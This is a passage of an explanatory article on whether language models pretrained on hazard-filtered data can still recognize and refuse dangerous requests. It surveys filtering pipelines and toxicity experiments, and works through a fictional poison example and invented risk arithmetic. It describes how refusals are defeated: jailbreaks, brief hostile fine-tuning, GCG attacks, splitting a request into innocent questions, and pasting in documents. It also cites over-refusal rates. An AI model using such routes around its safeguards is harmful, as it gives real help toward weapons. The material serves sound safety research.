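# Can a language model that was never taught about a hazard recognize and refuse requests about it?

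## How language models come to know about hazards and learn to refuse

Pretraining data filtering removes chosen text from the data that a language model learns from. Some AI developers use it as a safety measure, removing material on biological or chemical weapons, for example, so that the finished model is of little help to someone who wants to build one. Critics object that developers also want their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that has never seen any text about a danger may be unable to recognize that a request concerns it. The strength of this objection depends partly on the fact that a model's knowledge and its refusals come from different stages of training.

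### Pretraining and refusal training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining sets the network's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. A training program feeds in a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and keeps nudging the parameters so that the tokens that really came next would have received a slightly higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the loss

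$$L=-\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. Nobody picks out facts for the model to learn. If the text includes virology papers, then predicting them well takes some virology, and the model acquires it in the same way that it acquires recipes and football scores. "Knowing" means something modest in this field: the model gives right answers on a subject when the prompt does not contain them.

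A newly pretrained model continues text and is not yet very good at answering requests. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, much of which is fine-tuning, or further adjusting the same parameters on a far smaller set of chosen examples. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. In its simplest form, a developer fine-tunes the model on a mix of dangerous requests paired with short refusals and harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. The harmless requests are included so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

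The examples make a refusal the likely response to a certain kind of request. This procedure doesn't reward forgetting, so the parameters that encode the virology can stay almost unchanged. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues' earlier description of fine-tuning as usually adding a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model.

The best evidence for this picture comes from undoing the training. O'Brien and colleagues report that, before their own work, attackers could consistently defeat tamper-resistance methods with several hundred steps of further fine-tuning or fewer. That is very little training to teach a model a science from nothing, so most of the science was presumably there already. People who cannot change the model's parameters reach the same knowledge through jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around the refusal.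 *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge after pretraining, also fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

### How filtering works

Filtering happens earlier, on the training text itself. O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford described in unusual detail their pipeline for filtering out text about biological threats.

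The filter starts with a keyword blocklist. To build it, the team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had marked as threat-related, and then check each term again. Dropping terms that appear too often in general biology left 6,178, ranging from the alarming "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola) to the innocuous "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells". The team then ran a plain text search for these terms over about 410 million documents. The 91.58 percent of documents with fewer than two listed terms went straight into the training data.

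A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, scores each flagged document for threat-related content, and the pipeline discards those that score above a threshold. The team built the classifier by training ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labeled documents. At the team's preferred threshold of 0.0105, the pipeline removed 4.96 percent of the documents in the last and most carefully selected portion of the training data, while at 0.5 it removed 2.02 percent. A developer who wants a stricter filter can leave out the classifier and discard everything the blocklist flags.

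The team then pretrained models from scratch on what remained, and a matching model on the unfiltered text. A hazard-filtered model is one pretrained on data with the text about a chosen dangerous subject removed. For a fair comparison, both kinds of model had to process the same amount of text, so the filtered models went through their smaller collection slightly more than once. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which kept the amounts equal by starting from a larger pool of text. The most compute-intensive version of the O'Brien pipeline added only 0.83 percent to the computation that training needed.

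Three standard measures describe a filter's mistakes. Recall is the share of hazardous items that the filter catches. In one test, the blocklist caught 98 of every 100 threat-related papers. Precision is the share of caught items that really are hazardous, which was only 58 in 100 for the blocklist on that test. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter catches by mistake. The team's figures imply a rate of a little over one half on the same test, but the harmless documents in it were largely biology papers. On ordinary web text, the blocklist flagged only about 8 percent of all documents, rightly or wrongly.

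Under the two-term rule, a news story that names one listed virus and nothing else on the list stays in the data. So even with very high recall, a hazard-filtered model has probably been trained on some passing mentions of the subject being filtered out.

The O'Brien and Chen pipelines both use document filtering, which keeps or discards whole documents. Token filtering removes only the words and word pieces about the subject. Rathi and Radford motivate it with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. A document filter would have to discard the whole page to remove that sentence, while a token filter can keep the rest. But token filtering needs a classifier that scores every token in context, because a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computer security.

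Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In loss masking, the training program multiplies each term of the sum above by a factor $m_t$, which is 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for any other:

$$L_{\text{masked}}=-\sum_{t} m_t\,\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

In loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict the unwanted tokens, but it still receives them as context for the tokens that follow. In removal, the program also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder. The difference matters for recognition because, as Rathi and Radford point out, a model trained with loss masking may still form some internal representation of a word it never learned to produce. With removal, it can do so only from words that the classifier missed.

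### Why experiments use stand-ins

Published experiments rarely measure real weapons knowledge, because a good test would be hazardous to publish and most models that researchers can afford to pretrain are too weak to show dangerous abilities. Researchers instead choose a harmless subject and treat it as if it were dangerous. The "forget domain" is the subject the model is meant not to learn, and the "retain domain" contains the subjects it is meant to keep.

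The usual proxy for bioweapons knowledge is WMDP-Bio, a public set of roughly 1,270 multiple-choice questions, written by subject experts, on biology that is close to the threat but not itself dangerous. One question asks which viral vector delivers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Blind guessing among the four options scores 25 percent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. They removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, and used the remaining 868 as a stricter test. Even the stricter test covers only facts and doesn't measure laboratory skill.

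Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain and kept the closely related field of biology in the retain domain. Medicine is convenient because licensing exams supply ready-made questions and even fairly small models learn some of it. However, it resembles hazardous knowledge less closely than WMDP-Bio does. A model that learns to decline medical questions has learned to recognize a subject, but the text it did process doesn't describe that subject as forbidden or alarming, so success with medicine might not carry over to hazardous subjects.

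### Recognizing, refusing and failing to help

Three questions arise when a hazard-filtered model that has gone through refusal training receives a request about the missing subject. The first is whether anything in the model marks the request as dangerous, or at least as belonging to that subject. The second is whether the model declines. The third is whether its answer, if it gives one, is of any use to the person who asked. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, though people on both sides of the debate tend to conflate them.

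A jailbroken model with full knowledge may represent a request as dangerous and answer it anyway. Another model may refuse just because the request contains a surface cue, a word or phrasing such as "untraceable" that often accompanies harmful requests but is not what makes them harmful. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language companion to the paper of the same name, gives the opposite example of a model that never refuses a request about bombs but has no knowledge of how to make one. Such a model is unlikely to be much help, and its answers may be confabulations, which are fluent but made up.

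Developers already measure hazard-related knowledge and refusal separately in some areas. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, gives Muse Spark a score of 88.4 percent on WMDP-Bio and a refusal score of 98.0 percent on BioTIER, a test of refusals in biology. Muse Spark therefore has the stand-in knowledge but still refuses. The refusal score is for the deployed system, so other safeguards around the model may account for part of it.

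A refusal rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything scores 100 percent. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, such as declining to explain how vaccines work because the question names a virus. Meta reports over-refusal rates of 8.0 percent for Muse Spark and 2.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on OR-Bench, which tests for this fault. Both measures are essential for a hazard-filtered model, because it could reach a high refusal rate by declining anything unfamiliar.

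Recognition is harder to observe than refusal because a model can recognize a hazard without showing it in its answer. One tool for detecting recognition is the linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, which are the long list of numbers it computes while processing a token. Researchers write the activations as a vector $h$, fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ on labeled examples, and then predict a label such as "medical" whenever $w\cdot h+b>0$. Rathi and Radford used such a probe to test whether their filtered models still separated medical tokens from others. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it when it responds.

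A separate model, called a guard classifier, can also recognize hazards. It scores requests or answers and can block them, so it might stop a question about culturing anthrax before the main model responds. OpenAI explains that a traditional guard isn't given the written safety policy and has to infer the rule from examples labeled safe or unsafe. Because the guard and the main model can have different training data, the guard may recognize a hazard that the main model does not.

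A model can know more or less about a hazard, and the dispute depends on how much it knows. Concept-level knowledge is knowing that something exists, what kind of thing it is and that it is dangerous, for example that nerve agents are chemicals that kill people. Operational knowledge is knowing how to make, obtain or use the thing. Developers filter training data to remove operational knowledge. A blocklist can't separate the two kinds, so how much concept-level knowledge remains depends on the passing mentions it misses.

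### Which developers report filtering

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models whose parameters anyone can download. It reports that OpenAI filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using filters built for GPT-4o. OpenAI then taught the models to refuse in post-training through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The models therefore combine filtered pretraining data with trained refusals, the combination that the critics doubt. OpenAI describes the filtering for GPT-5 more generally, saying that it used safety classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual content involving minors.

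Meta lists filtering of the training data first among the protections built into Muse Spark. In their 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues also cite Google's report on Gemma 3 and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on filtering. The experiment by Chen and colleagues was research at Anthropic and does not establish what the company removed from the training data of any released Claude model.

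None of the developers that O'Brien and colleagues cite says precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering they describe into eight kinds, from lists of banned websites to toxicity classifiers. They found no mention of such filtering for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and an early Claude. Most of the eight kinds target offensive or low-quality text rather than technical knowledge of weapons.

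A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge in question. Meta's Muse Spark scored 88.4 percent on WMDP-Bio, close to the 88.7 percent that Meta measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the 90.1 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta may have removed something narrower and more dangerous than WMDP-Bio covers, but by the field's usual measure Muse Spark still has knowledge of biology close to the threat, so its refusals cannot show how a model without that knowledge would behave.

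## The argument that refusing requires knowing, and how much knowing it requires

Rathi and Radford cite Jeff Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a short essay about racism, when they set out the objection to hazard filtering. Wu worried that companies were selling access to models pretrained on uncurated web text, with few assurances about how the models would behave. He compared filtering out racist documents, in the hope that the model never learns to write such material, with leaving them in and adding a fine-tuning stage. The second approach treats pretraining as "learning knowledge" and fine-tuning as "learning behavior". During fine-tuning, the model might learn to argue against a racist thesis when a user asks for an essay defending it.

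Wu preferred fine-tuning to filtering in principle, though he thought it was harder because it requires good examples and difficult decisions about how the model should behave. He thought filtering just let developers avoid those decisions. In an analogy he called very imperfect, he said that parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it, not just shelter the child from it. He had no strong opinion on what developers should do at the time, and he agreed that the pretraining data needed improvement.

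Wu also predicted that filtering should work less well as models get better at generalizing, because a good enough model could work out the intent behind a racist essay without having trained on anything similar. A model that can work out how to write a racist essay could presumably also recognize a request for one. So if Wu is right, filtering may fail to prevent the harmful output, but it may still leave the model able to recognize requests it should refuse.

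The essay doesn't discuss weapons, and its argument about racism doesn't automatically apply to them. Racism is partly a tendency in how a model writes, while weapons chemistry is a body of knowledge, so filtering may affect the two differently.

Applied to hazards, the argument has four premises:

1. A model refuses dangerous requests reliably only if it recognizes them as dangerous.
2. It recognizes them only if it knows about the hazard.
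3. Filtering takes that knowledge away.
4. A model that fails to refuse a dangerous request gives dangerous help.

If all four were true, a hazard-filtered model would help with requests that an unfiltered model refuses. Each of them needs some qualification.

### Refusing without recognizing

A model can refuse a request without recognizing any danger, because of a surface cue or because the text is unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford suspect that unfamiliarity explains why refusal training can work on a model that never learned medicine. The model only has to separate words it learned to predict from words it didn't, which is much simpler than judging whether a passage is toxic.

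Relying on unfamiliarity is enough if the developer just wants the model to decline questions it has no answer to. It does not allow finer control, such as refusing questions about one removed subject while answering questions about another. It also fails when a dangerous request contains only ordinary words, because nothing in the request is unfamiliar to the model.

### Knowing that something is dangerous and knowing how to make it

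Even if a model needs knowledge to recognize a hazardous request, it is unclear which kind it needs. The distinction between concept-level and operational knowledge resembles the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. For people, the first kind is often enough, since someone who knows only that nerve agents kill would still recognize that a request for a recipe is dangerous.

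It isn't obvious that language models work the same way. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parameters that models use to produce harmful answers. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and gave each parameter $W$ a score,

$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on the harmful answer. Setting $W$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$, so a strongly negative score marks a parameter that helps to produce the answer. The team set the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, sparing those that mattered most for ordinary tasks. The cut came to between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of all parameters, which in a model with 8 billion of them is 40,000 to 80,000.

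After the cut, the models produced far less harmful content, even under jailbreaks. They could still mostly refuse harmful requests, explain what made them harmful, and tell them from harmless ones. Damaging a model's ability to refuse also left its ability to produce harmful content intact. The altered models often refused even when the prompt only asked them to explain or classify a request, so the team had to start the answer for them to test whether they could still do those tasks.

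This is good evidence against the strong version of the premise, that a model must be able to produce a harmful answer to recognize a request for one. It is much weaker evidence about hazard-filtered models. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the altered models on harmful examples, the models largely recovered, which means much of the knowledge had been in the parameters all along. The team also didn't filter anything out before pretraining, so text about how to make dangerous things may have helped the models learn to recognize danger. An experiment that starts from an already trained model can't rule that out.

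### Four levels of knowledge

An invented example shows how much knowledge recognition takes. Suppose that tarvelin is a deadly poison in the wing cases of a marsh beetle. Dye makers buy the dried wing cases and soak them in water to get a green pigment, but soaking them in warm oil draws out the poison instead. (The poison, the beetle and the chemistry are all fictional.) A model could know about tarvelin at four levels:

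- The name: "tarvelin" is a word for some substance.
- The category and its danger: tarvelin is a poison, and small amounts of it kill people.
- The link: soaking these wing cases in warm oil, which looks like a craft project, is a step toward tarvelin.
- The operational detail: which temperatures, times and purification steps give a usable poison.

The name and the category are concept-level knowledge, and the detail is operational knowledge. The link falls between the two, since it is more than most people know about any poison but is not a recipe.

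Different requests take different levels to recognize:

| Request | Least knowledge that marks it as dangerous | Knowledge that a useful answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I poison a well with tarvelin?" | None about tarvelin, since the request states the aim | Operational detail |
| "How do I make tarvelin?" | The category and its danger | Operational detail |
| "How long should I soak marsh beetle wing cases in warm oil?" | The link | General chemistry may be enough |
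| "My beetle extract turned from green to amber. Should I heat it again?" | Possibly the operational detail | General chemistry may be enough for a partial answer |
| "Which oils dissolve waxy substances?" | No level is enough without other evidence | General chemistry |

A model that knows only the name "tarvelin" could still learn, in refusal training, to decline every question that contains the word, including questions about how hospitals treat tarvelin poisoning. Knowing the category allows the model to refuse a request for a recipe and still answer one about treatment.

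The premises look weakest for the direct question, "How do I make tarvelin?" A model can know what category of thing tarvelin is, which is enough to recognize the request, without knowing the operational detail needed to answer it. Such a model would refuse, and if it failed to refuse, it could give little help.

The question about soaking wing cases is the difficult one. A competent chemist who had never heard of tarvelin could give sensible advice on extracting something from a beetle with warm oil, and would have no reason to hesitate. A hazard-filtered model with good general chemistry is in the same position. It lacks the link between the beetle and tarvelin, so it fails to recognize the danger but can still give useful advice. Suppliers of synthetic DNA face a similar problem when an order looks ordinary, which is one reason they have experts review some orders.

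The question about the color of the extract is harder still, because only someone who knows the procedure would recognize the change from green to amber as a stage of it. In this case, the critics have a point that refusing can require even operational knowledge. The earlier conversation might reveal the purpose, but a careful attacker would start a new one.

### What filtering takes away

Filters remove more of some of the four levels than others. A two-term blocklist would catch a paper on extracting the poison but could miss a news story about deaths from tarvelin, so the model probably keeps some concept-level knowledge and loses most of the operational detail. It probably loses the link too, because most people who write about the wing cases and the warm oil also write the technical papers.

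Refusal training can also restore some of the filtered knowledge. If the developer fine-tunes a filtered model on a few hundred requests for tarvelin paired with refusals, the examples teach the model the name and associate it with something the model should not provide. The developer could add a sentence to each refusal saying that tarvelin is a poison. Teaching the model which innocent-looking steps lead to the poison is riskier, because a list of those steps is useful to a poisoner. A developer who wants the model to recognize every disguised request would end up restoring much of what the filter removed.

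### The reply that a model unable to help need not refuse

Developers of filtered models instead reject the premise that failing to refuse amounts to dangerous help. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a model that never refuses a request about bombs but doesn't know how to make one. On this view, it hardly matters whether the model recognizes the question about wing cases, as long as its answer is useless.

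The reply is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Attackers can fine-tune such a model to remove its refusals, so it matters little if filtering the training data weakened them.

But the reply depends on the model being unable to help, and there are several ways it could regain that ability. The simplest is for the user to supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. An attacker could paste in a technical paper he doesn't understand and ask for an explanation, and the model would need only general reading ability and some background science to give one.

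Search tools have much the same effect, and the attacker doesn't have to find the paper. In 2025 the team played this down in a footnote, reasoning that someone with a search tool could use it directly, so the model would add little. Kyle O'Brien, the paper's first author, has since changed his mind. In a 2026 forum post, he wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety, and that he was somewhat worried his earlier work had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". He now thinks he gave too much weight to the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026 he had agents running his experiments around the clock, and he found them enormously helpful even though he already knew how to code. Someone who already has the documents might likewise gain a lot from a model that can work through them.

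Rathi and Radford also expect that very capable models might learn a subject removed from their training data from a few examples found with a search tool. But they argue that a model working out a subject for itself must reason at length in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, which gives a guard classifier much more to judge than the request alone. They recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

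Filtering can also leave a model with some of the knowledge it was meant to remove. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose training data it had filtered to remove material on cyberattacks while keeping general coding skills. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express, the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures, but still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, but if they are roughly right, this model can certainly help an attacker and should still have to refuse.

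Hacking may be an especially hard case because so much of it is ordinary programming. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post about storing sensitive knowledge in removable parts of a model, raises the possibility that some dual-use capabilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. A commenter on one of O'Brien's posts similarly objected that a model that knows nothing about bombs by name might still design one if a user asked for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. The commenter accepted that models had so far been bad at such reconstruction, but doubted that more capable ones would be.

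An attacker who already knows the overall plan can also divide the work into a series of questions and assemble the answers. Each question can be like the last one in the table, about oils and waxy substances, which needs no knowledge of tarvelin and gives no sign of it. Filtering does little to make the model less useful for these parts, since the answers draw on knowledge that the developer meant to keep. Such questions would be hard for an unfiltered model to refuse too.

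### A worked example with invented numbers

The dispute comes down to two quantities. Let $m$ be the share of dangerous requests that a model misses, meaning that it doesn't refuse them, and let $u$ be the share of those missed requests that it answers usefully. The share of dangerous requests that end in harmful help is then

$$H=m\times u.$$

All the numbers in the following table are invented. "Knowing" stands for an unfiltered model and "ignorant" for a hazard-filtered one.

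| Model | Document supplied? | Missed ($m$) | Answered usefully ($u$) | Harmful help ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | No | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Ignorant | No | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Knowing | Yes | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Ignorant | Yes | 30% | 70% | 21% |

When no document is supplied, the filtered model misses six times as many requests as the unfiltered model but gives less than half as much harmful help. The filtered model would be safer even if the critics were entirely right about recognition. If it missed every request, it would still help with only 5 percent of them, barely more than the unfiltered model does.

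Its advantage disappears if its answers become good enough. The break-even point against the knowing model's 4 percent is

$$u=\frac{0.04}{0.30}\approx 0.13.$$

So the ignorant model is safer as long as it gives useful answers to fewer than about 13 percent of the requests it misses. More generally, a model that misses six times as many requests has to be less than one-sixth as useful on them to be safer. A benchmark score isn't $u$, but Moonshot's filtered model kept about nine-tenths of the unfiltered version's score on the company's test, far more than one-sixth.

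With a document in the prompt, the result flips, and the ignorant model gives more than four times as much harmful help as the knowing one. In practice some attackers would have a document and others wouldn't. If $d$ is the share of dangerous requests that come with one, then the two models are equally harmful when

$$0.015(1-d)+0.21d=0.04(1-d)+0.045d,$$

which gives $d\approx 0.13$. (That this is so close to the other break-even point is a coincidence.) On these numbers the filtered model is the safer choice only if fewer than about one dangerous request in eight comes with a document. That share isn't fixed, either. Once attackers learn that a model is ignorant but reads well, they have a good reason to bring documents.

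The most doubtful figure in the table may be the 5 percent miss rate for a knowing model with a document. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine unfiltered or at least widely knowledgeable models 1,357 harmful texts with harmless-sounding instructions, such as to translate, summarize or extend the text. When asked to translate, the models produced harmful output for about 51 percent of the texts on average. If a knowing model missed 51 percent of requests with documents and answered 90 percent of those usefully, it would give harmful help on 46 percent of them, compared with 21 percent for the ignorant model. But the same instructions would probably get past the ignorant model too, so it would be odd to keep its miss rate at 30 percent.

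Chu and colleagues measured something slightly different from $m\times u$. They had an uncensored model write the harmful texts, and they counted an output as harmful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged it. A faithful translation of a hateful rant therefore counts, even though the user already had the rant. Still, their results give reason not to assume that a model that knows about a hazard will refuse to work on it. The models varied widely. Llama 3 produced harmful output on an average of 0.178 of the nine tasks per text, and Qwen3 on 3.942. Explicitly telling the models to check for safety substantially reduced the harmful output, which suggests that they could often recognize the material but weren't checking for it.

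The two shares in the formula also depend on each other, which makes $u$ difficult to estimate from a test of hazardous knowledge. A filtered model with refusal training will probably refuse the requests that name the poison, which are the ones it would have answered worst. The requests it misses are more likely to resemble the question about wing cases and warm oil, where general chemistry is enough for a decent answer. A model could therefore score near chance on questions about tarvelin and still give fairly useful answers to the dangerous requests it fails to refuse.

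## Experiments that removed toxic and harmful text

Jeff Wu's essay was about racism, and the experiments that best support his argument also deal with offensive or broadly harmful text rather than weapons science. Three research teams pretrained small models on varying amounts of this material, then tested how well the models identified it or how easily later training could correct their behavior. All three found some disadvantage in leaving the material out, though several effects were small.

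### Recognizing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing about the training data at a time. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a classifier trained on forum comments that people had rated for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. The mildest filter discarded documents that scored above 0.95, and the strictest discarded everything above 0.3. An "inverse" filter discarded the least toxic documents, those below 0.06.

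The team then fine-tuned every model on the same labeled examples of toxic and harmless text before testing it, so any systematic difference between the models should come from pretraining. The table gives results for models pretrained on C4, a large collection of web pages. ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and DynaHate contains deliberately difficult examples of hate speech, collected in several rounds.

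| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | ToxiGen score | DynaHate score (round 4) | Average change in identification | Average change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92.2% | 91.4 | 85.7 | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 91.1 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.6 | 83.9 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 90.5 | 81.9 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 90.2 | 75.6 | −5.2% | −52.1% |

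The strictest filter roughly halved toxic output, but it also made the model worse at identifying toxicity, mostly on DynaHate. The score fell by 8.6 points on the fourth round of DynaHate and by less than one point on ToxiGen. If hazardous requests followed the same pattern, a filtered model would do almost as well as an unfiltered one on plain requests and noticeably worse on tricky ones.

Other results from the same team suggest that the amount of text removed doesn't fully explain the drop in identification, even though the strictest filter removed nearly 40 percent, which might make a model worse at everything. The team ran similar experiments on the Pile, a collection that mixes web pages with books, scientific papers and computer code. Removing the code and mathematics took out about 19 percent of the Pile, and identification improved by 0.2 percent. Removing documents with toxicity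 scores above 0.5 took out almost exactly as much, but identification fell by 1.6 percent. Even the strictest filter lowered identification by only 2.7 percent on the Pile.

The smaller differences may also be noise, since the team ran each experiment only once. Longpre and colleagues list two sets of baseline scores for unfiltered C4, one for the toxicity filters and one for a separate set of quality filters, and these differ by as much as 1.9 points on a single test. The gain from the inverse filter is about that size and may not be real, but the 8.6-point drop on DynaHate is much too large to dismiss as noise.

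The team advised developers to prioritize the ability to identify toxicity during pretraining and to curb toxic output later by other means, much as Wu had proposed two years earlier. However, these tests measured how well models classified statements, not whether they refused requests. The most heavily filtered model also still knew a good deal about toxicity, since it scored 75.6 on the hardest test.

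Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided the problem of lost text by adding toxic material instead of removing it. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and mixed in posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum where discussion is unrestricted and often abusive. The posts made up 0 to 25 percent of the data, in steps of five percentage points, and the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They pretrained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, twice on each mixture. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at answering whether ToxiGen statements were toxic.

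Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A network often represents a feature of its input, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of its activations. It has to represent more features than that space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular and some of them overlap. If $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 along the direction of feature $i$, the team defines the feature's entanglement as

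$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

The value is 0 if the feature is perpendicular to every other feature, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another feature, in which case adjusting either one also changes the other.

The team first tried this out on a toy network with twelve features and only four dimensions. With $N$ features and $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

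$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}=\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11\times 4}}\approx 0.43.$$

The toy network didn't get near that limit, and its ordinary features had an entanglement of around 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, but became less so as the team added examples of them. By analogy, a language model trained on very little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction that it also uses for unrelated things.

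To look for the effect in Olmo-1B, Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to the model's attention heads, the components that pass information from one token to another. They compared a model trained with no 4chan text to one trained with 25 percent. Average probe accuracy was higher in the model trained with 4chan text, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. The effect is therefore probably real, but it is small for such a drastic change in the data. That model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, and those are the heads that matter for the correction method described below.

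The small gap counts against the argument that a model must know about a hazard to refuse requests about it. C4 is cleaned web text, but it presumably still contains some rude remarks and some articles about racism. These seem to have been enough for the model trained without 4chan text to represent toxicity nearly as well as the model trained with it.

### Correcting the model afterwards

The title of Li and colleagues' paper refers to what happens after pretraining. Before any correction, the model trained on data with 10 percent 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained on clean data. The team then applied several corrections to both models, had them continue 3,000 ToxiGen prompts, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective API.

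| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Steering shifts the activations of the 30 chosen attention heads while the model writes, moving them away from toxicity along the direction that the probes found, without changing any parameters. A better probe gives a better direction, so it makes sense that steering benefited most from the 4chan text.

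After every one of these corrections, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the clean model. The comparison under strong steering is a little unfair, though, because steering also worsens a model's ordinary predictions. Strong steering raised the loss on general web text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model, but only from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean model. A better comparison uses the weakly steered 4chan model, which had a toxicity of 16.25 and a loss of 2.65, both lower than the strongly steered clean model's. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the weakly steered 4chan model had a toxicity of 20.09, about the same as the clean model under medium steering, which had a toxicity of 20.41 and a loss of 2.72.

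Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10 percent of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share by experiment, and that 25 percent is far too much.

Of all these corrections, supervised fine-tuning is the closest to refusal training in its simplest form, and there the benefit of the 4chan text was less than two points. The gain with direct preference optimization was more than eleven points, so the effect is not limited to steering. But the team used general-purpose instructions and preferences for both, with no special emphasis on declining requests. The results show that a model trained on more toxic text can be easier to make polite, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would be easier to teach it to refuse.

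Li and colleagues came closer to measuring refusal in a small jailbreak experiment. They used GCG, an automated method, to find prompts that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about equally often against the clean model (80 percent) and the 10 percent model (82 percent). With strong steering, it succeeded 46 percent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 percent of the time against the 10 percent model.

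That last difference is 15 requests out of 200. If the two sets of results are independent, the difference is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more, and some attacks may have failed because the model could no longer write a coherent answer.

### Removing harmful text or explaining it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, ran the experiment that critics of filtering can most reasonably cite, because it covers harmful requests in general and includes refusal training. The team gave web documents a harm score from 0 (safe) to 5, using a language model and a smaller classifier and taking whichever score was higher. They then pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data:

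- Raw data: all the web text, whatever its score.
- Filtered only: documents with a score of 0 and nothing else.
- Rewritten text added: the score-0 documents plus new versions of documents that scored 1 to 3, which a language model had rewritten to explain the sensitive content.
- Refusals added: all of the above plus dialogues based on documents that scored 4 or 5, in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person declines and gives a reason.
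- Moral education added: all of the above plus articles, made from those dialogues, about why the behavior is wrong.

For example, the team rewrote a web page about a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original has only a caption and the website's comment form. In the new version, a child asks her mother about the picture, and the mother explains what lynching was and how it was connected to racism. A model trained on the new version still learns that lynchings happened, and also that they were terrible.

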